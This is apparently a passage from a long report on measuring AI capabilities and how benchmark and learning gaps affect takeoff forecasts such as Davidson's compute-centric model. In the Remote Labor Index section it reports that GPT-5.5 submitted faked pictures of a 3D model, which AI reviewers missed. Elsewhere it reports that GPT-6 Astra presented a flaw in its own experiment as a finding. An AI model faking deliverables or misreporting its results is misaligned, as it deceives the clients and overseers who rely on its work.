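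Equal multiples of human task time also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

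A long horizon doesn't show whether a model can learn. Someone who spends 27 hours on a programming task probably spends some of that time learning how unfamiliar code works. A model might finish the same task because it picks up the code quickly from its context, or because its training data included thousands of similar programs. Its horizon is the same either way. Models also attempt each task separately, so the horizon doesn't measure whether a model would do much better after ten similar tasks.

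### Work that is easy to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He puts this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected about four times. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range.

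On programming work that is easy to check, an AI can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Easy checking also helps in training.

Greenblatt tried the approach on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse. The AI then did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. It did far worse on an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time there on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas or choosing between them. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

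However, METR's newer tests point the same way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability have clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

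Horizons are much shorter for ordinary work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's agents perform on its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). So models usually fail at some kinds of work even in programming, where they are supposed to be strongest.

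Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading. He compares time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete, at an 80% success rate. He finds that benchmarks would predict a horizon 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. But he inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, not from METR's tests of the same models, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

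Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and random internal ones at only a factor of two or three. Both estimates could be roughly right, because Greenblatt was discussing 50% success and Naam 80%. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks but are 80% reliable only up to 12 minutes, b in the formula is a little under 0.6. With b that low, the success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer, and agents often fail at short tasks too. Many of those failures must be due to something other than length, such as how easily the agent can check its work or how much it knows about the company's systems.

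### Complete paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring task coverage than METR's tasks do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is accepted.

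Xinzhiyuan (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, reported the latest results on 12 July:

| Agent | When | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | between the two rounds | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in under a year, but not all of the gain came from better models. In the July round, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Fable 5 attempted 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

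The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, which would have made the index much cheaper to run. The AI reviewers ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could catch this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

On this index, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI, so a forecaster can't convert a time horizon into coverage of remote work. The index comes fairly close to measuring snapshot coverage of freelance commissions, because the agent gets a brief and some files but no time to get to know the client. For the same reason, it can't show how AI would compare with a freelancer who has worked for that client for a year.

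In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks that Epoch AI's staff have experience doing, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

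Some of the failures showed poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Another failure was closer to a failure to learn. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a crowded chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one. Hong and colleagues found that picking up patterns from examples was a general weakness.

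Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks as AI masters them makes the test more informative about the remaining tasks, but the score can then stay low while task coverage rises. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the employee standard.

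### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games first. The test compares the number of actions a model needs to finish each level with the median for the people who finished it.

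When the test appeared in March 2026, frontier models could hardly play. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on games hidden from the public. Its score depended heavily on how much information it retained during play. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model kept only the notes it selected to carry forward. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions so it could keep using them.

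| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show results for the same model weights. When the model failed with only its notes, it had probably lost track of things it was able to work out. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the amount of effort it put into each step made little difference.

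In that set-up and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. By this measure of sample efficiency, GPT-6 Astra is better than an ordinary person.

Some of the rise since March may come from a change in scoring, though, rather than from progress. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation originally compared players with the second-best human on each level. That standard was so tight that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. ARC Prize now uses the median, which is easier to match. This change can't explain most of the rise, since a model that now needs half as many actions as the median person would have scored well above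 1% on any reasonable scale.

The test also counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. The full benchmark has 135 games, so the run cost at least $139 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted.

Prior knowledge is a more serious problem when treating the score as a measure of learning ability. Chollet's formula penalises prior knowledge, but counting actions within a game does not. The games are meant to require only very basic knowledge, such as how objects behave. But a language model has already been trained on text about many other games, and a developer could also train it on the public games or on new ones of the same kind. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising their solutions, but it can still practise the general skill of working out small games with fixed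 rules.

That skill would still be useful, and people also bring plenty of practice to the games. ARC-AGI-3's more important limit is that jobs are rarely as predictable or clearly defined as its games. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is a definite goal. The graphic designer at Epoch had to learn what her colleagues would think looked good, which she couldn't have learned by trying moves in a game. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test lacks the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

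### What the model keeps afterwards

GPT-6 Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game without any change to its weights. A person who had won a game would presumably play it better a week later than they did the first time. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether the model would too if nobody had saved its notes or reasoning, and neither do METR's tasks, the Remote Labor Index or Epoch's tasks.

The zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for long-term memory storage in October 2025 do measure retention. They treat a very large context as compensation for missing memory rather than as memory, so the preserved reasoning that helped GPT-6 Astra so much would not by itself raise that score. Their results are more than a year old and cover none of the models that lead the tests of late 2026. They also assess the model more than the products built around it. An agent with good saved notes might look much better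 in practice than a zero suggests, and the score does not measure how quickly a company can retrain a model.

Current systems are much more sample-efficient within a session than in training. GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game within a session in fewer moves than a person, but according to Patel, putting a new professional skill into a model's weights still takes at least hundreds of human experts. A forecaster would conclude that AI learns faster than people from the games alone, or far more slowly from training alone.

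### Learning curves

A person who is still improving at a task after a month may eventually overtake a model that stopped improving after an hour, even if the person started out much worse. Kokotajlo has named the slope of performance against time spent as evidence that would change his forecast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to measuring such a curve, but for people and AI working together. METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so a newer model evidently helps the pair move along the curve faster. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement over the day came from the person learning about the program, or what would have happened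 in a second week.

Longer runs by AI alone suggest that how much it gains from extra time depends on feedback. In Greenblatt's software projects, the AI kept making progress through what would have taken a human months, because it could keep using tests to find what to fix. Even there, it tended to stop too early, and he had to tell it to continue. On the research problem, where it needed better ideas, it spent most of the extra time on small adjustments. The Remote Labor Index gives similar evidence, since the Center for AI Safety thinks extra spending improved the work because a second agent critiqued it.

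But a project can improve without the worker getting better at the job. After months of testing and repair, Greenblatt's AI had a better program, but the model that wrote it had not changed. To find out whether a worker is learning, one has to compare its performance on successive jobs.

Suppose a person takes ten hours to write a client's first monthly report and six hours to write the tenth, while a model takes two hours for each. The model's learning curve is flat, but it is still three times as fast as the person on the tenth report. Suppose also that the client scores the person's first report 50 out of 100 and each later one 5 points higher, while the model gets 70 every time. Their scores are equal on the fifth report, and the person scores higher from the sixth. A test that used only the first report would rate the model higher on both speed and quality, and would not show that the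 client might prefer the person by the sixth month.

None of the tests described here follows models and people through a series of related jobs in this way, so the evidence for a flat curve is mostly indirect. It consists of the models' fixed weights, their scores of zero for long-term memory, and complaints from users such as Patel that models don't get better with practice. This evidence makes a flat curve likely for a model without notes, but it doesn't show how much a model with a well-designed store of notes would improve from job to job.

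### How close current models are to the broad performer

Current models can do less than the broad performer, which starts with 90 of the economy's 100 tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. His definition excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. The automation rate of 16.1% on whole freelance projects is far below 90%, though newer models would presumably score higher. The rate is also just under the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff begins, but it doesn't measure his milestone, because freelance commissions are a small and unusual part of cognitive work and he allows a year of preparation, which the index does not.

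They also learn better than the broad performer when the learning takes place within one session and the feedback is clear. Under those conditions, the gap between skill and learning ability has narrowed very quickly, as scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in less than a year. It is less clear how far this extends to messier situations. Epoch's test suggests that it did not extend very far as of October, since the same GPT-6 Astra that mastered the games misread the results of its own experiment.

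The models of 2026 don't normally change their weights in use, and no result described here shows one getting better at a job over months as a new employee would. Their skill has meanwhile risen fast, largely because developers keep training new models, so the gap between what models can do and what they can lastingly learn for themselves has, if anything, grown. An employer gains little from a worker who has to relearn the job every day, so a forecaster who wants to know whether these systems will behave like the broad performer in the economy should give more weight to this gap than to the one models have closed in the games.

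## How the milestone changes a modelled takeoff

A gap between skill and learning ability affects a forecast through the steps that turn task coverage into dates. Davidson's steps are in the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI research and the wider economy that accompanies his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Others have since rerun the model with newer data, so it is a good example of how a wrong milestone affects a forecast.

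### How the model works

Davidson measures training in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. He assumes that some number of FLOP, possibly an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. In his model, better algorithms only reduce that number. He therefore counts effective FLOP, the number a developer would have needed with 2020 algorithms to get the same result.

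The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies the efficiency of the algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars that go into the largest training run. The result is the effective compute of that run.
2. It converts effective compute into task coverage. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them.
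3. It works out how much this AI adds to research on algorithms, research on chips and the production of everything else.
4. The research yields better algorithms and cheaper computing, and the extra output leaves more money for training, so the next run is larger.

People's own spending also rises. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wake-up" in the model, when investors realise what AI could be worth. Davidson places it when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Research also gets harder over time. He estimates that total past spending on AI algorithms has to double for their efficiency to rise by a factor of about 2.4.

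### How wide is the gap?

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the two amounts of compute in the second step. From 10^32 to 10^36 is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This is Davidson's best guess, and he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. His evidence is weak, as he acknowledges, and it doesn't agree:

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
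| AGI needs 10^36 effective FLOP, and 10^27 would not be enough for 20% of tasks | less than 9 |
| GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and two more such improvements might cross the gap | about 5 |
| Intelligence rises with brain size in people and animals | about 2 |
| Automating only part of a job is difficult in practice | narrower than otherwise |
| Some tasks may need training on examples that each take months of thought | more than 5 |

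The estimate from brains is based on data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that pattern held, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, but thinks 120 points would be enough to cross the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks. A model ten times bigger needs roughly 100 times the training compute, since it also trains on more data. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gets an even smaller figure from chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many synapses as ours. If no amount of training would get a chimpanzee to 20% of tasks, a model three times bigger might be enough to cross the gap, which would take only ten times the compute.

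The argument from partial automation is that the tasks in a job are entangled, so AI that could take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation might be nearly good enough to take over all of it. The last item in the table is a reason to expect a wider gap between partial and full automation, because training on examples that each take a month of thought, instead of ten seconds, could cost about five orders of magnitude more.

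Some of this disagreement may be about learning. People and chimpanzees learn all their lives, so comparing their brains indicates how much extra size helps something that already learns well. The weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3 stayed fixed during use. If systems like them can do 20% of tasks but only a good learner can do the rest, the brain comparison doesn't cover the hardest part of getting from 20% to 100%.

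### From a gap to a number of years

The simplest estimate is a division:

takeoff length ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ growth in effective compute per year

with both in orders of magnitude. Leaving out any help from AI, Davidson expected growth to average 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Four divided by 0.5 is eight years.

Growth starts above the average, at about 0.7 a year, while developers can still claim a larger share of existing chips, and drops to about 0.4 when they no longer can. Narrow gaps therefore take especially little time to cross. Davidson estimated that a gap of two would take only two or three years.

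The full model gives different answers depending on what it includes:

| Calculation in 2023 | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division | 8 years |
| Full model without automation by AI | 12 years |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 years |

Modelling investment more carefully and adding bottlenecks lengthens takeoff to 12 years. AI's growing share of the work then shortens it to five. Davidson found that a simple calculation gives almost the same speed-up. It assumes that coverage x would rise from 20% to 100% at a steady pace without AI's help, and that AI multiplies this pace by 1 ÷ (1 − x). Without AI's help, the rise takes 0.8 units of time. With it, the time is the area under the line 1 − x between those points, which is 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32, so progress is 2.5 times as fast on average.

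The simulated median is shorter still, for two reasons. Davidson rejected combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs are shorter than 0.8 years, and a tenth are longer than 12.5 years. Another version, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a median of 3.6 years and puts AGI in 2045 instead of 2043, so the first decimal place of either median means very little.

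### What newer data imply

These forecasts date from 2023, and effective compute has since grown much faster than the 2.5 times a year in the original model. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox updated the model with figures from Epoch AI and found growth of about 12 times a year. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so dividing a gap of four orders of magnitude by this rate now gives 3.7 years.

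Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which Davidson built on. Both assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition test, which was easy by later standards, and progress at the frontier turned out to be faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three newer estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year.

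Crox also changed the model's starting point. He judged that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked forward from there to the compute that full automation would need. His answer was 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP instead of 10^36. (He counts from the algorithms of 2022, not 2020.)

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
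| New estimate of present coverage | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

With both changes, the modelled takeoff starts in 2026 and lasts less than three years. Crox then considered several scenarios, including some with spending limits, and settled on about 2030. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

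The new coverage estimate by itself moved the end date by eight years, more than the new compute data did. It is also the weaker of the two, since Crox says it is hard to ground in evidence and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25% to 15%. The growth figures may also be out of date, because they stop in 2025, before the much faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in 2026.

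### Where learning enters

The model ties coverage to training compute, though it lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson estimates this could bring full automation forward by about five years. The model doesn't represent skills that a system learns on the job, so a forecaster can include them only indirectly, by changing the gap.

If strong learning arrives before AI reaches 20% coverage, the remaining tasks may need little extra training, because the system can learn most of them itself. A gap of one order of magnitude takes two years at Davidson's 2023 pace, or about 11 months at the pace Crox found.

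The last tasks might instead depend on learning. AI might reach 20% through broad pretraining and practice on tasks that are easy to check, then need far more compute to handle work that people master over months. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 16 years at the old pace and a little over seven at the new one. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, use the same gap and pace for their conservative case. Their aggressive case combines a gap of one order of magnitude with growth of two a year, giving a takeoff of six months.

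A length of takeoff doesn't settle the dates, however. Take the standard case, in which AI reaches 20% in year 0 and 100% in year 8. A forecaster can change the gap by moving either end:

| Gap | Takeoff | 100% reached if 20% stays in year 0 | 20% reached if 100% stays in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | year 2 | year 6 |
| 4 | 8 years | year 8 | year 0 |
| 8 | 16 years | year 16 | eight years before year 0 |

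Early learning could therefore bring AGI forward by six years. Or it could leave the date of AGI unchanged but reduce what AI does before then, delaying the 20% milestone by six years. Both count as a two-year takeoff, but a government would want to know which to expect.

Sixteen years is probably too long for the late-learning case, because the simple division leaves out AI's own contribution. Davidson used to worry more that the last 10% of tasks would be a bottleneck. He now expects AI that can do 90% of tasks to speed up research and attract so much investment that AI can do the rest fairly soon. That seems right if more compute or ordinary research can supply the missing capabilities.

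A takeoff model based on effective compute may not be right if learning requires a fundamentally new algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers usually define effective compute by plotting capability against training compute and measuring the factor by which a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. This works when the old method could eventually have reached the same capability with more compute. If no amount of compute would have been enough, there is no factor to measure, so effective compute can't represent the discovery. Davidson explicitly limits his framework to improving and scaling up current approaches.

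In that case, takeoff lasts as long as it takes to find the algorithm, train a system with it, and have that system learn the remaining tasks. If researchers have a constant 10% chance of finding the algorithm each year, the median wait is 6.6 years. With a 5% chance, it is 13.5 years. Faster growth in compute shortens the wait only if it helps the search, for example by allowing more experiments or more AI researchers. If researchers find the algorithm before AI reaches 20% and takeoff begins, takeoff could be very short.

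Kokotajlo has considered something similar for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, in which new paradigms would have some chance each year of changing the trend. Leaving them out has not hurt these models' accuracy much so far. Astral Codex Ten finds no paradigm shift between Cotra's 2020 forecast and early 2026, only a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. This is decent evidence that scaling can go a long way without a new paradigm, but weaker evidence that it can supply human-like learning, since the models behind this progress still had fixed weights.

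### What a miscount does to the forecast

An error in coverage also changes how much help the forecaster expects from AI. If AI can do a share x of tasks, Davidson's model multiplies output by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The lower figure comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. The upper one adds the effect of having unlimited AI on the automated tasks. How much that helps depends on ρ (rho), a negative number that describes how far plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The further ρ is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3:

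| Coverage | Lowest factor | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Suppose tests put coverage at 50%, but companies can use AI for only 20% of tasks because the others depend on what a worker learns in a particular workplace. The forecaster will expect output to rise by a factor of 2 to 8 when the true range is 1.25 to 1.95. Davidson applies the same formula to research, so the forecast will also overstate the speed of AI research by a factor of 1.6 to 4.1. Better algorithms then arrive too early in the simulation, which raises coverage again in the next step.

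The upper figures depend heavily on ρ, for which Davidson has little evidence. If ρ were −1, the highest factor at 50% coverage would be 4 instead of 8. The formula also describes an immediate boost, which shrinks over a longer takeoff because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Miscounting task coverage also changes how far AI seems to be from full automation. In the model's code, 50% coverage is three-sevenths of the way across the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI at 50% has 2.3 left, while AI at 20% has all four. By the simple division, a forecaster who mistakes 20% for 50% will therefore expect full automation in 4.6 years instead of eight. This is also why Crox's estimate of present coverage had such a large effect.

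The error is in the opposite direction for the fast learner, which can do only 5% of tasks when it first appears. The code puts AI with 5% coverage 5.4 orders of magnitude short of AGI, or almost 11 years away at the 2023 pace. But in the main example, the fast learner would teach itself every task in nine and a half months. No reasonable value for the gap corrects this, because the fast learner gains its skills on the job, while the model assumes they require a bigger training run.

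### When errors cancel

The length of a takeoff is its end date minus its start date, so

error in length = error in end date − error in start date

where a positive error means that the date is too late. If AI really reaches 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2036, errors of two years have these effects:

| Error | Start | End | Measured takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| Both dates two years late | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
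| Start two years late | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years |
| Start two years early | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| End two years early | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years |

A forecast can therefore get the length of takeoff right even if its start and end dates are both wrong. Forecasters can also misjudge the length without misdating AGI. If they judge coverage by revenue and notice the 20% milestone two years late, for example, takeoff will look two years shorter, but that gives them no reason to expect AGI sooner or later.

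Tests made up of one-off tasks are likely to date the start of takeoff too early, because they leave out what workers learn over months. The end date is less affected, since AI can't reach 100% of tasks without learning as well as professionals do. Takeoff then looks longer than it is. For an AI that learns fast, snapshot coverage, which counts only what the AI can do without preparation, puts both dates later than they would be if the AI had a year to prepare, so the errors partly cancel in the length of takeoff.

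All of these mistakes misdate events without changing when they happen. But if AI capable of 20% of tasks really does arrive later, it has had less time to help with research, which can delay AGI itself. Davidson found that if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, so the start of takeoff must move five years later. Someone who concludes that AI has less usable coverage than people thought should therefore first ask whether the model was also wrong about how much AI helps with research. If it was, AGI will probably come later.

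That relationship also depends on holding the model's other inputs fixed, which may not be realistic. Poor learning could make the last tasks harder to automate and also make AI a worse substitute for researchers. Takeoff could then be longer and AGI later. A quirk in the model's code also affects the late-learning case. If a forecaster raises the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^40 effective FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% coverage at 10^32, the code lowers the requirement for 5% coverage from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.1, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. As a result, investors in the simulation recognize AI's potential sooner.

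Counting backwards from full automation avoids relying on the 20% milestone, though it still requires defining that endpoint. In Davidson's simulations, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away.

### Uneven strengths and missing inputs

Davidson expects a wide gap mainly because AI's strengths relative to people vary greatly from task to task. AI does well where there is plenty of data, where memorising a lot helps, where answers are easy to check and where mistakes do little harm. It could therefore pass 20% long before it can do everything. He points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of which was in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. The evidence from brain size doesn't reflect this unevenness, because it treats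 intelligence as a single scale. When Davidson models takeoff on a single scale, it takes only about six months to two years.

Results since 2023 support him on this point. Models have become extremely strong at software that is easy to check, yet they fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Progress also sped up on only three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined when reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A single figure for growth in effective compute may therefore be about right for some tasks and much too high for others.

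A system's strengths can be uneven for reasons other than poor learning, such as unreliability or an inability to interpret drawings. But learning ability determines how long the unevenness lasts, since a good learner can work on whatever it is bad at. A wide gap is the better assumption for systems whose developers have to add skills one at a time. If a strong learner appears, the argument for a wide gap is much weaker.

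In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter gives five reasons to expect later dates. One is that language models lacked common sense and could not reason abstractly, so progress might pause until somebody made a breakthrough. This no longer describes the models well, since GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Progress could still pause, but a lack of lasting learning is now a better reason to expect that than a lack of abstract reasoning.

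Kannegieter also argues that adding researchers speeds up research less than the model assumes, because they duplicate each other's work. On Davidson's best-guess settings, a much larger penalty for duplication delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter using other settings found a delay of only two or three years, and doubted that the penalty should apply when AI makes existing researchers faster, since that adds nobody to duplicate work. This objection is fair for AI assistants, but weaker for thousands of AI researchers working in parallel.

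Kannegieter's complaint about data matters more for learning. Davidson acknowledges that the model has no separate input for data or training environments. He suggests that a fuller version might have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data. He warns that good data, unlike compute, was not already doubling every one to three years. Sample efficiency would matter directly in such a model. A system that could learn each new task from a tenth of the examples would need a tenth as much data to cross the gap, even if it covered no more tasks on the first day.

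## AI research as the tasks that drive takeoff

Counting tasks across the whole economy and waiting for human-like learning could both give the wrong date for takeoff. AI that is good at AI research can speed up its own development even if it can't run a restaurant or remember yesterday's work. If AI research were one of 100 equal tasks in the economy, a system that could do only AI research would have 1% coverage, far below the 20% at which Davidson's takeoff starts, but it might soon produce systems that could do the other 99.

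Davidson's model includes this feedback as one part of a simulated economy. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model around the feedback. The model forecasts how much AI will automate and speed up research on AI software, then uses that forecast to estimate AI's other abilities. The forecasters say these estimates are very rough.

### From coding to superintelligence

The model's main milestones are:

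| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, with judgement matching the best human researcher's |
| TED-AI | AI matches or beats the top human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

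In the December 2025 version, the forecasters predicted when AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. They guessed how long a horizon AC would need, then adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

Getting from AC to SAR depends on what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better coding gets experiments running sooner, but once AI writes code almost instantly, further gains in coding help less and less because chips are scarce and a company still has to wait for its computers to run the experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, and the forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each one as a median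 researcher.

After SAR, the question is whether better taste leads to still better taste quickly enough. Assuming that only taste improves, the forecasters ask how long AI takes to double the speed of research, and how long the next doubling takes. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, they will all fit into 20 months (6 ÷ 0.3), however many there are before AI reaches whatever limits intelligence has. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, the first four take about 32 months.

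The slower case is the model's median with Lifland's settings. Doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and 17% are at least as fast as the 70% case. Growth in computing power speeds up all of these takeoffs. His simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. This seems right because the result depends heavily on how fast taste improves.

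### The last coding tasks

Partial coverage is still a problem when the focus is on research, because coding also consists of many tasks. One of the model's parameters sets how their difficulty varies. AI might automate nearly all of them at about the same level of capability, or it might automate most of them early and the rest only once it is far more capable.

If AI can do 90% of coding tasks and engineers spread themselves over the remaining tenth, they can work at most ten times as fast. AC could be a few months away if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder, or years away if there is a long tail of much harder ones. The tail plausibly includes decisions that depend on months of working on the same system, where a lack of lasting learning would hurt most. The parameter for the tail's length covers any reason for a tail, so poor learning enters the model only through the forecaster's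 guess about that length.

### The revisions of 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

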